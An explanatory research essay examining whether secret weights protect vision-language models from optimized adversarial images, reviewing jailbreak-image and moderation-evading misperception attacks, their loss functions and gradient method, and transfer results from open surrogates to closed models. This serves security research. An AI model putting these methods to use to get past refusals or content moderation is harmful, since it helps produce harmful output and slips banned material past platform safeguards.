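# Whether withholding model weights protects multimodal systems from optimized image attacks

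## What an attacker lacks when the weights are secret

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are VLMs, and companies use such models to describe photographs, read documents and screen uploaded pictures. The developers of the best-known VLMs sell access to the answers but keep the weights, the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training, on their own servers. This stops competitors from running a copy. It also hinders attackers who use an algorithm to adjust an image's pixels until the model produces the output they want. The standard algorithm for such optimized image attacks needs the weights, and it works very reliably on open models, whose weights anyone can download. It is harder to say how much secrecy protects a closed model, and the answer depends on what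 the attacker wants the image to do.

### From pixels to an answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on vision-language models (VLMs), describes a VLM as a function $f_\theta$ from an image and a text to an output, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Most modern VLMs build this function from three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a connector converts those vectors into input for a language model, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

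Google's open model Gemma 3 takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Its encoder, a SigLIP network with about 417 million weights, divides the image into 4,096 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and produces a vector for each. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring squares reduces them to 256, and a linear projection (one matrix multiplication) gives these the width that the language model expects. The language model has no separate input for images. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, for example, the image vectors go into the context "like the embedding of any other token", according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

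The basic design has changed little in three years. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the open model LLaVA, joined a ready-made encoder (CLIP) to a ready-made language model with a single trainable matrix. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network in place of the matrix, and an encoder that started from the published SigLIP-2 weights and was trained further. Developers of closed models disclose much less about their designs. If any of them also start from a public encoder, part of their secret $\theta$ may closely resemble weights that anyone can download.

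### One step of the attack

The attacker starts with an ordinary image $x$ and a target output $y$, and looks for a perturbation $\delta$, a list of small changes with one entry for every pixel value:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

The loss $L$ is a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to produce $y$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the most that any red, green or blue value in the image may change. A budget of 8 (papers write 8/255) allows changes of up to 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a viewer will hardly notice.

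The usual way to solve this is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test of image classifiers. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose a little. The attacker moves each value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction lowers the loss, then pulls back any value that has left the budget (the projection, $\Pi$), and repeats:

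$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Mądry and colleagues use a plus sign where this formula has a minus sign because their attacker raises the loss on the correct label, while the attacker here lowers the loss on a chosen label.

Suppose a toy model has two pixels and makes one decision. It computes a score $z = 0.3x_1 - 0.1x_2 - 17$ and gives the answer the attacker wants with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The original image is (100, 150), so $z = -2$ and $p$ is about 12%. With the loss $L = -\log p$, the gradient is $-(1-p)$ times the two weights, or roughly (−0.26, +0.09), so raising the first pixel or lowering the second reduces the loss. With a budget of 8 levels per pixel and a step of 5, the first step leads to (105, 145), where $z = 0$ and $p$ is 50%. The second would lead to (110, 140), but that changes each pixel by 10 levels,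 so the projection pulls it back to (108, 142), where $z = 1.2$ and $p$ is 77%.

That calculation relied on knowing the weights, 0.3 and −0.1. An attacker without them would not know which way to change each pixel, but could still guess. Raising both pixels by 8 gives 40%, and getting both directions wrong gives about half of one percent. Two pixels allow only four combinations of directions, so an attacker could easily try them all. A colour image at Gemma 3's resolution has about 2.4 million values. In a simplified linear model where each value counts equally, moving all of them the right way shifts the score about 1,550 times as far as a typical random choice of directions (the ratio is the square root of the number of values).

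Even partial knowledge can be dangerous. In the same linear model, an attacker who has the right direction for just 51% of the values gets 2% of the full effect, about thirty times what random guessing yields. Real VLMs are far from linear, so the figure only illustrates the mechanism, but it shows why an attacker might try using a gradient from a different model.

In a real VLM the gradient passes back through all three parts. Write $v$ for the encoder's vectors and $h$ for the visual tokens that the connector makes of them. The chain rule then gives

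$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial v}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_h L$$

The rightmost factor uses the language model's weights to determine which change in the visual tokens would make the target answer more likely. The middle factor uses the connector's weights to convert that into a desired change in the encoder's vectors, and the leftmost uses the encoder's weights to convert that into a change in the pixels. An attacker who is missing one factor cannot compute the product, but may still be able to use the others.

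### Two goals, two losses

A jailbreak image serves to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. The user asks for instructions for a violent crime, say, and the model declines; the user attaches the image and asks again, and the model answers. To build such an image the attacker collects harmful requests $q_i$ with compliant answers $y_i$, and minimizes

$$L_{\text{jailbreak}} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x+\delta,\, q_i)$$

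which is the form that Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used. The sum over many requests matters, because the attacker wants one image that also works for requests outside the collection.

A misperception image serves to make a model report content that a human viewer does not see. VLMs already work in content moderation, as Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, note. Someone uploads a banned picture, perhaps a recruitment poster for an extremist group, with its pixels adjusted so that the moderating model describes a landscape. The platform publishes it, and its users see the poster. Here the question $q$ is innocent ("what does this picture show?") and the target is a false description:

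$$L_{\text{misperception}} = -\log p_\theta(y_{\text{false}} \mid x+\delta,\, q)$$

The two losses look nearly identical when written this way, and an attacker who has all the weights can minimize either with the same few lines of code, though the losses differ in other ways.

One difference between jailbreaking and evading moderation is the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, which limits how much the attacker can change the image. A user who wants a refused answer submits the image themselves and has nobody to deceive, so it can look like coloured noise. An attacker trying to get a poster past moderation must keep it legible, so $\varepsilon$ has to be small. Defences that promise resistance only to small perturbations are therefore of limited use against jailbreak images.

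Misperception and compliance also differ in how much of $\theta$ the attacker needs, which is probably the more important difference for closed models. To cause misperception, the attacker can use the vision encoder $E$ alone, picking a harmless picture $x'$ and minimizing the distance $\lVert E(x+\delta) - E(x') \rVert^2$. If the encoder's vectors for the poster match those for a landscape, the language model has little other information about the image. It is harder to get compliance this way, because the refusal comes from the language model. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Image Hijacks*, between attacks that change the data in an image and attacks that hide instructions in it. They report that they could not bring an image's vectors close enough to those of a written prompt, and so had to optimize through the whole model.

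### What attackers with the weights have achieved

The first demonstrations date from the summer of 2023, before GPT-4's image input was public. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked three small open VLMs (MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter) and made all three produce toxic text they had chosen in every attempt. The best text-only attacks they tried on Vicuna, the aligned language model inside MiniGPT-4, succeeded at most 8% of the time. They attribute the difference to pixel values being nearly continuous, which lets a gradient guide the search directly, whereas words are discrete. However, they used a loose criterion for success, counting any output that contained the chosen words anywhere.

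Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, came closer to a practical jailbreak. They optimized one image on 66 derogatory sentences, then paired it with 40 harmful instructions, most of them unrelated to those sentences. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, MiniGPT-4's compliance rose from 50% to 80% for instructions about violence and crime, and from 26% to 62% for identity attacks. MiniGPT-4's safeguards were weak to begin with, since it already complied with half of the violence and crime instructions when shown an ordinary photograph.

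Bailey and colleagues used a LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, a language model with more thorough safety training. With an unmodified picture of the Eiffel Tower it complied with 4% of harmful requests. With the optimized version, at a budget of 8/255, it complied with 92%, by the researchers' own reading of the answers to 100 held-out requests. The effect had a floor: 76% at a budget of 4, and only 8% at a budget of 2. An optimized string of text reached 82% on the same model, so for this goal the image was the better tool by a modest margin. (The same method could also make LLaVA print a fixed sentence or leak the user's private text, which matters when a stranger plants the image on a web page. The mathematics is that of the jailbreak, with a different target answer.)

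Later work continued to find this weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized images against open VLMs with a range of encoders and language models, and jailbroke every one they attacked. An image optimized against a single model succeeded in fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina et al., 2025) reports success rates of up to 93% on some models with a single image. All these results come from open models. Developers of closed models may train them to resist better, but outsiders cannot run this test on them, and it would be unwise to assume that a frontier model would resist an attacker who had its weights.

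### Ways round a secret

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Researchers usually divide knowledge into three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the architecture and all the weights, and can therefore compute gradients. One with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access is anything in between, and its definition varies. Ye and colleagues use the term for knowledge of the architecture or of intermediate features without the full weights, but for closed VLMs the case to worry about is an attacker who has the actual weights of one component.

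Keeping $\theta$ secret in principle limits an attacker to black-box rather than white-box access. The attacker can partly compensate for not having $\theta$ in four ways.

An attacker can compute the gradient on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target, and hope the resulting image transfers, meaning it also works on the closed model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this mostly fails for jailbreak images. If the closed model shares a component with an open one, the attacker can use the real weights of that component. This can work for jailbreaks too: *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) reports a high success rate on several VLMs for attack images made with access to the vision encoder only. If the full weights leak, or somebody steals them or trains a close copy, the attacker can again compute the gradient directly. An attacker can also work without any weights, by estimating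 useful changes to an image from the model's answers to many slightly different versions of it.

MITRE's *Reliance on Security Through Obscurity*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a protection mechanism "whose strength depends heavily on its obscurity", such that knowing its algorithms or key data is enough to defeat it. Judging by the white-box results, a VLM whose only defence against optimized images is the secrecy of its weights fits that description. The longer version of the entry, reproduced in GCVE's *Reliance on Security Through Obscurity*, says that obscurity can be a small part of a layered defence because it makes more work for an attacker, but that it becomes a significant risk when it is the primary means of protection.

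The extra work that secrecy creates for an attacker can be measured. Mądry and colleagues made a similar measurement on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Their hardened classifier kept 46% accuracy against an attacker with its weights and 64% against weaker attacks made without them. Secrecy preserved 18 percentage points of accuracy but did not make the classifier safe. For a VLM, the extra work includes computing time to attack surrogates, queries that the provider charges for and can monitor, replacing accounts lost when the provider notices, and trying many images that fail before one succeeds. This work can suddenly decrease if the weights leak or a developer publishes the encoder that its closed model uses. The protection from secret weights therefore depends on how much work they add to a successful attack, for which of the two goals, and for how long.

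## Whether jailbreak images built on open models work on other models

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for jailbreak images that transfer between models and mostly failed to find any, although in early 2024 there were good reasons to expect that an image optimized on an open model would also jailbreak closed ones. Images that fool one image classifier often fool others too. In 2023 Zou and colleagues optimized short strings of text on open language models and used them to jailbreak GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. Their method, GCG, uses the gradient to choose tokens to add to a request. Open VLMs were already easier to jailbreak with images than with text, so images seemed likely to transfer at least as well.

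### Attacking one model, or eight

The researchers worked with more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they built themselves. Most belong to Prismatic, a suite of research models with different combinations of vision encoder, language model, training data and training procedure. This variety let them check whether jailbreak images transferred better between models that shared one of these features.

They used the jailbreak loss from the previous section, summed over every attacked model $m$ as well as every request:

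$$L(x) = -\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \sum_{n} \log p_m(y_n \mid x,\, q_n)$$

If the set $\mathcal{M}$ contains eight models, the same image has to raise the probability of compliance on all of them. The image's pixels could take any values.

The researchers measured success by having Claude 3 Opus, a closed model, rate each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful, and useful to somebody with bad intentions). They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100%, so a score of 50% means an average rating of 3 and doesn't directly measure how many attempts succeeded. They had also tried two classifiers made for this kind of judgement, LlamaGuard 2 and one from the HarmBench project, but these often disagreed with the researchers' own reading of the answers.

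Schaeffer and colleagues first attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. The images had little or no effect on any model but the one attacked, even when the two models had the same encoder or the same language model. The result was the same whether or not the language model had gone through safety training, whichever of three collections of requests they used, and whether the image began as noise or as a photograph.

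People who attack classifiers often optimize against several at once, hoping to find a weakness they all share. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three sets of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its set and none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, and optimizing for much longer did not make the images work on other models.

Surprisingly, optimizing an image to jailbreak eight models is as easy as optimizing one to jailbreak a single model. The researchers tentatively suggest that an image gives the optimizer too much freedom. A GCG string of 20 tokens can take roughly $10^{100}$ forms, while a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels can take about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. The optimizer may therefore be able to exploit a separate quirk of each model without finding a common weakness.

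The linear model from the previous section shows how this could happen. Suppose eight models have unrelated weights, and the attacker moves each pixel value in the direction that strengthens the attack on most of the eight. The image then has a little over a quarter of the full effect on each of them, which at Gemma 3's resolution is still about 420 times the effect of random guessing, but it does no better than chance on a ninth model with unrelated weights. If real VLMs behave at all like this, an attacker would do better to restrict the image than to add more models.

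### How alike two models have to be

The researchers then looked for cases where transfer should be easier. They took four VLMs that shared a CLIP encoder, a Vicuna language model and the connector's random starting values, and differed only in their training data. One was trained on LLaVA's instruction data, and the other three on that data plus one or two further datasets. An image optimized on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself. The image therefore kept between a third and three fifths of its effect when transferred.

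Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized an image on a VLM that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later checkpoints (saved versions) of the same model. The image worked best on the checkpoints at 1.25 and 1.5 passes and less well at two. After three passes, the model scored about 40% with the image and about 30% without any attack. Training changes a model's internal representations, and a later section discusses the idea that these representations explain why transfer fails.

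Many developers train a model in two stages, first the connector alone and then the connector and language model together, while others train both together from the start. An image optimized on a one-stage model had no effect on a two-stage model that began from identical components. The first of the two stages changes only the connector, so the researchers suspect that transfer depends heavily on how visual information enters the language model. If they are right, a closed model could contain a public encoder and a public language model and still resist an image built on another model with the same two parts.

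Schaeffer and colleagues achieved strong transfer only when they attacked several near-copies of the target together. They took nine variants of the same VLM, picked one as the target, and optimized an image on one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved with the number of attacked models, and with eight the target's score came close to the maximum. The only exception was the two-stage model, on which even an image optimized on all eight others failed.

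An attacker will rarely have eight near-copies of a closed model, though this could happen if the developer fine-tuned it from a published one, a case discussed in a later section. These results offer an attacker very little against an independently trained model. However, all the targets were open and small by current standards, with language models of at most 13 billion weights. The researchers also lacked the computing power for more sophisticated attacks, and they write that "we do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist".

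### Models that turn pictures into tokens

The VLMs in that study all have a separate encoder and connector. An early-fusion model instead turns images into discrete tokens, handles them the same way as words, and trains on both from the start. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) write in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* that the leading closed models are shifting towards this design. They tested Meta's Chameleon family, the only open early-fusion models at the time.

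Early fusion makes even a white-box attack harder. Chameleon computes 1,024 vectors for an image and replaces each with an entry from a fixed list. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change which entries are chosen, so the gradient doesn't indicate how to adjust the image. Rando and colleagues trained a small network to approximate the replacement step smoothly and computed gradients through that network instead. Their best image raised compliance on Chameleon-7B from 2.5% to 72.5% on requests not used in the optimization.

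That figure somewhat overstates the attack's success, because the imitation network was still in place during the test. For images made for a single request, Rando and colleagues also report results with the image passed through the model's normal path, as it would be in a deployed product. The success rate fell from 70% to zero for one version of the attack and from 71% to 47.5% for the other.

Even so, the attack images had almost no effect on other models. Chameleon-30B, a larger model from the same family, complied with none of the requests, with or without an attack image. A LLaVA-1.6 model complied with 8.8% of the 80 requests without an attack and 10% with one, a difference of one request. GCG text strings optimized on the same Chameleon-7B transferred better, raising compliance to as much as 6.3% on Chameleon-30B and 41.3% on LLaVA-1.6. On this evidence, an attacker who has only a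 surrogate model and wants only compliance would do better to optimize text than an image.

### How much of the effect is the prompt

Some researchers have claimed better transfer, but their claims need to be checked against how the target model responds without the image. In 2024, Niu and colleagues reported jailbreak images that transferred to four open VLMs. They counted any answer that did not begin with one of a set of standard refusals as a success, so nonsense counted too, and they gave no figures for unattacked models. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target model the request from the study's showcase example without any image, they got almost the same harmful answer.

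The most serious later attempt is UltraBreak, which Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, built on a single surrogate, a Qwen2-VL model with 7 billion weights. They restrict the image, much as the argument about too much freedom recommends. In simplified form, they minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\left[L_{\text{sem}}(T(x))\right] + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(x)$$

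Here $T$ randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the image, differently at each step, so only patterns that survive these changes are useful. $\mathrm{TV}$ (total variation) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which penalizes fine-grained noise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss $L_{\text{sem}}$ rewards answers close in meaning to the target, whereas earlier attacks required its exact words. The resulting images contain shapes that look a little like letters.

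UltraBreak also changes the text. It rewords each request and tells the model how to begin its answer. Cui and colleagues ran the reworded requests without the image on several open models, which makes it possible to see how much each part contributes. These are the shares of harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench that four of them answered:

| Open target model | Plain request | Reworded request, no image | Reworded request with image |
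|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2% | 10% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 21% | 91% | 93% |

On LLaVA-1.6 the wording accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect, but on the other three models the image did. Across the four models, the image added about 32 percentage points on AdvBench and about 31 on SafeBench, a second collection. These figures come from a HarmBench classifier, a type of judge that Schaeffer and colleagues had come to distrust. But a different scoring method, which grades how specific and convincing an answer is, also showed a rise on all four models.

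Jailbreak images can transfer between open models from different developers, and an attacker does not need a large ensemble to make them transfer. The 2024 results therefore do not hold for all VLMs.

UltraBreak works much less well on closed models. Cui and colleagues tested it on three small commercial models, after removing the most harmful requests from the test set. Compliance rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 50 requests, so each rise would be only five to seven extra answers.

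Cui and colleagues give no text-only figures for these three models, so the wording could explain almost none of the increase or almost all of it. The open models in the table show both patterns. An older attack that optimizes an image and text together did about as well as UltraBreak (38%) on GPT-4.1-nano, but it reached only 6% on the Gemini model and zero on Claude 3 Haiku.

The effect disappeared on larger models. GPT-5's compliance rate went from 24% to 26%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 30% to 20%. (These models complied surprisingly often with no attack at all, so either many of the requests were fairly mild or the classifier counted responses as compliant too readily.) Cui and colleagues attribute the result to the gap in size between the surrogate and its targets. In their tests on open Qwen models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and weakened with a larger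 target. They lacked the computing power to use a surrogate anywhere near the size of a frontier model, so these results don't rule out that an attacker with more could achieve better transfer.

### A hundred images per request

*FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025; published at CVPR 2026) found that an ordinary jailbreak image works only within a very narrow range of conditions. Shifting the attacked model's weights by as little as 0.0002 could make the image fail. A separately trained model's weights will differ by far more than that, so the image is unlikely to work on it.

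Lin and colleagues traced this fragility to the optimization, which makes the image depend on very particular features in the network's early layers and on fine pixel-level detail that has little to do with what a picture shows. They demonstrated the first by blending the internal features of a jailbreak image with those of an ordinary picture. At layer 31, the attack still worked when 40% of the blend came from the ordinary picture, but at layer 11 it needed more than 90% to come from the jailbreak image. FORCE adds a penalty to the loss that pushes the image towards a wider range of early-layer features, and it reduces the fine detail whenever its influence grows too large.

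Lin and colleagues sent the harmful requests unaltered, so clever rewording can't explain their results. The number of attempts makes those results hard to interpret. They made 100 images on the surrogate, LLaVA-1.5, tried them on each request, and counted a success if any of them worked.

On those terms, FORCE succeeded on 1% to 3% of requests to GPT-5, 1% to 5% of those to Claude Sonnet 4 and 6% to 19% of those to Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the collection of requests. Ordinary projected gradient descent succeeded on 0% to 1%, 1% to 3% and 4% to 16%, respectively. The paper reports an average improvement of 70%, but in that average a rise from one request in a hundred to two counts as a 100% improvement. In a stricter test on one collection, with a single image per request, FORCE succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5, none to Claude and 3% to Gemini.

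Even these small numbers may overstate the images' effect. The paper does not report how often the models would have complied if someone had sent the same request 100 times with an ordinary picture. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they occasionally answer a request they would normally refuse. If a model did so once in a thousand attempts, a hundred attempts would produce at least one compliant answer for about 10% of requests. On two of the three collections, FORCE's results on Gemini were no higher than that.

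The example answers in the paper are also fairly mild. GPT-5's answer gives safety advice about cannabis edibles, and Claude Sonnet 4's discusses licensed pest control. Gemini's describes well-known ways of intercepting network traffic, then explains how to guard against them.

The same gap affects the results on open models, which look much stronger. On AdvBench, FORCE succeeded on 44% of requests to LLaVA-1.6 and the ordinary attack on 35%. But Cui and colleagues found that the same model answered 21% of AdvBench requests with no attack, and without needing a hundred tries. FORCE succeeded on at most 3% of AdvBench requests to either of two better-defended open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Meta's Llama 3.2.

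Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method "still falls short of a practical attack" on commercial models. They attribute this to early fusion, arguing that few of the weaknesses among a model's tokens correspond to changes an attacker can make to pixels. Early fusion may be part of the reason, but they count Qwen2.5-VL as an early-fusion model even though it has a separate vision encoder, much as LLaVA does. UltraBreak also reached 36% on Qwen2.5-VL. The target's training and the choice of surrogate probably matter at least as much as the architecture.

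Across UltraBreak and FORCE, the measured gain on GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet models is at most a few extra answers per hundred requests, and may be zero. This finding applies only to compliance, and misperception images have had far more success against closed models, as a later section shows.

Other groups have kept working on jailbreak transfer in 2026. *GPO-V* (2026) reports jailbreak images that transfer between diffusion VLMs, which fill in many words of an answer at once instead of one token at a time. *Mosaic* (2026) targets closed models and notes that most earlier gradient-based attacks targeted models that resembled the surrogate. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (October 2026) seeks jailbreaks that work across many requests and many models. To show that an image has jailbroken a closed model, such work needs to report how often the model complies with the same text paired with an ordinary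 image, over the same number of attempts.

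## Whether secret weights work like a secret key

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can hide a short key and change it if somebody gives it away, but it cannot count on hiding the design of its ciphers, because the enemy will eventually capture equipment or people.

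Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the principle to machine learning. They advise anyone testing a defence to assume that the attacker knows how it works. They allow the defender a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker who queries the system can't extract any information about it. Generating new random numbers for each input meets both conditions. Adding a fixed random vector to a classifier's output fails the second, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

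The developer of a closed VLM could claim to follow Kerckhoffs's principle. Researchers have published the general recipe for building a VLM, and the developer keeps only the weights secret, so the weights would be the key.

### The case for the analogy

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), a paper on openness in AI, criticizes secrecy but grants that hiding a system's workings can protect it. If a developer has already put in the best protection available, attackers may have a harder time when they must first figure out how the system works. The paper objects that over decades secrecy has tended to weaken systems indirectly. For instance, a VLM developer who relies on secret weights may feel less pressure to fix a weakness that outsiders can't find.

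Weights also look like an excellent key. Cipher keys usually have 128 or 256 bits, whereas even a small language model, with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each, has over 100 billion bits of weights. Nobody is going to guess them. A nearly correct guess may not be enough either, since Lin and colleagues found that a tiny shift in the attacked model's weights could make a jailbreak image fail. Similarly, decrypting a message with a key that has one wrong bit produces nonsense.

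### Replacing, sharing and approximating

A new cipher key takes almost no time to generate, but new weights for a frontier model take months to train. Fine-tuning is much faster, but it may not change the weights enough to stop attacks optimized on the old ones. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on three datasets for up to 800 steps and saved versions along the way, which gave them 13 closely related models. They attacked these with soft prompts, which are sequences of optimized vectors fed directly into a language model in place of words. A soft prompt optimized on one version consistently worked on others. Soft prompts almost never transferred between independently developed language models.

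A developer whose weights had leaked therefore could not count on a few hundred steps of fine-tuning to restore the protection. Longer training might do more, because two further passes through a VLM's training data removed most of the effect of Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak image.

Cipher keys are also independent, so a thief who steals one bank's key learns nothing about another's. Models from different developers train on much the same web pages and pictures, and text attacks show that they share weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues optimized GCG strings on two Prismatic VLMs at a time and tested them on 14 others, without any images. Success ranged from zero to 100%, so for the worst-affected VLMs, having different weights gave no protection against this attack. Success tended to be higher when the VLMs shared a language model, while sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference.

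Whether approximate weights are useful to an attacker depends on how the attacker makes the image. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the optimizer has too much freedom, constraining the image should help it transfer. Cui and colleagues later ran a version of UltraBreak without its constraints. The resulting image still worked well on the surrogate but failed on other models, whereas the constrained image worked on several. The constraints improved transfer without making the surrogate's weights any more similar to the targets' weights. With a secure cipher, an attacker could not make a wrong key work by finding a better way to use it.

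### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta and colleagues explain the failure of image jailbreaks differently. They start from a network that turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ numbers, its representation $\phi(x)$, and computes one output from that list with a set of weights $w$:

$$f(x) = w^\top \phi(x)$$

A second network uses the same representation after multiplication by an invertible matrix, and adjusts its output weights to compensate:

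$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w$$

Its output is $\tilde w^\top \tilde\phi(x) = w^\top Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = w^\top\phi(x)$, so the two networks give the same answer to every input, although their weights and internal numbers differ.

Now suppose an attacker reaches inside and adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the representation itself. The first network's output changes by $w^\top\delta$, and the second's by $\tilde w^\top\delta = w^\top Q\,\delta$. These can be equal for one particular $\delta$ by luck. For them to be equal whatever $\delta$ the attacker chooses, the matrix must satisfy

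$$w^\top Q = w^\top$$

which Gupta and colleagues write as $w^TQ = w$. In words, $Q$ must leave the output weights as they are, and an arbitrary invertible matrix will not do that.

As a two-dimensional example of the problem, let $w = (2, 0)$ and $\phi(x) = (3, 5)$, so the output is 6, and let $Q$ be a quarter turn. The second network then has the representation (5, −3) and the output weights (0, −2), which also give 6. Adding 1 to the first number of the representation raises the first network's output to 8 but leaves the second's at 6, because the second network's weight on that number is zero.

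With many dimensions, a random rotation almost always ruins the attack. If the attacker can add a perturbation of limited length, the best choice against the first network points along $w$. The share of its effect that carries over to the second network is

$$R = \frac{w^\top Q\,w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

which is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. A random rotation (strictly, a random orthogonal matrix, which may also include a reflection) sends $w$ in a uniformly random direction, so $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so the average of $R^2$ is $1/H$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean is zero and the variance is $1/H$.

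Several open language models with 7 or 8 billion weights have $H = 4096$. The standard deviation of $R$ is then $1/64$, or about 0.016, so the attack typically keeps between 1 and 2% of its strength, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way. Gupta and colleagues also prove a bound on larger values:

$$\Pr(|R| \ge t) \le 2\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)\,t^2\right)$$

For $t = 0.1$ this gives at most about 2.6 in a billion. An attacker who knows the function perfectly, but not the rotation, can do practically no better than guess a direction at random.

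### Where pictures diverge

To see whether real VLMs differ in this way, Gupta and colleagues gave several of them the same 100 small photographs and compared their internal vectors after the vision encoder, after the connector, and in the last layer of the language model. After the connector, no two VLMs had similar vectors. In the last layer, the vectors of VLMs with the same language model were very similar again.

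They then skipped the encoder and connector and directly optimized the vectors that the connector had produced for an image, to make the language model comply. These attacks did transfer to other VLMs, which fits Schaeffer and colleagues' suspicion that transfer depends heavily on the connector.

The result also suggests that too much freedom is not the whole explanation. Optimizing the connector's output gives an attacker more freedom than optimizing pixels, yet the attack transferred. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, the connector produces 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, about seven times as many values as there are in the image.

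This result is harder to reconcile with the failure of soft prompts, which are also vectors fed straight into a language model, to transfer between independently developed models. Perhaps the VLMs in the successful test had closely related language models. Prismatic includes versions built on Llama 2 and on Vicuna, and the Vicuna version it uses is a fine-tuned Llama 2. If so, the experiment suggests that connectors block transfer between VLMs with related language models, but it leaves open what would happen between VLMs with unrelated ones. In any case, a customer of a closed VLM can upload only an image and can't insert vectors after the connector, so attacks inserted there help locate the barrier to transfer but don't provide a way past it.

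None of these experiments covers early-fusion models, which have no separate connector. But Gupta and colleagues write that most very large frontier models are of this type. They suggest that jailbreak images failed to transfer between Chameleon models because those models also represent images differently, but they did not measure this.

### Why scrambling the weights would not help

In the mathematical model, the two networks compute the same function, so if $x + \delta$ produces a harmful answer in one, it produces the same answer in the other, whatever $Q$ is. Because an image is an input to the whole VLM, re-encoding the weights without changing the function cannot stop an image attack.

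Suppose a developer takes a published VLM and randomly reorders the 4,096 units in the middle of its connector, rearranging the weights on either side to match. There are more than $10^{13{,}000}$ possible orders, so nobody could guess the developer's choice. But the VLM would answer exactly as before, and every image optimized on the published version would still work. Gupta and colleagues suggest randomly permuting weights as a possible defence, which could stop an attacker who inserts vectors into the middle of the network but not one who uploads an image.

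Gupta and colleagues describe images as attacks on a VLM's representations, because the connector's output resembles a perturbation of the language model's internal state. This description is fair, but it doesn't by itself explain why an image that works on one VLM fails on another. That happens only if the two VLMs respond differently to the same pixels, which means they compute different functions, at least on optimized images. Different connectors protect a closed model only to the extent that they cause this difference.

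This may be why secrecy works better against jailbreak images than against misperception images. All developers train their VLMs to describe ordinary pictures correctly, which makes the functions similar on questions about what a picture shows. But developers don't train VLMs on how coloured noise should affect refusals, so the functions can differ there.

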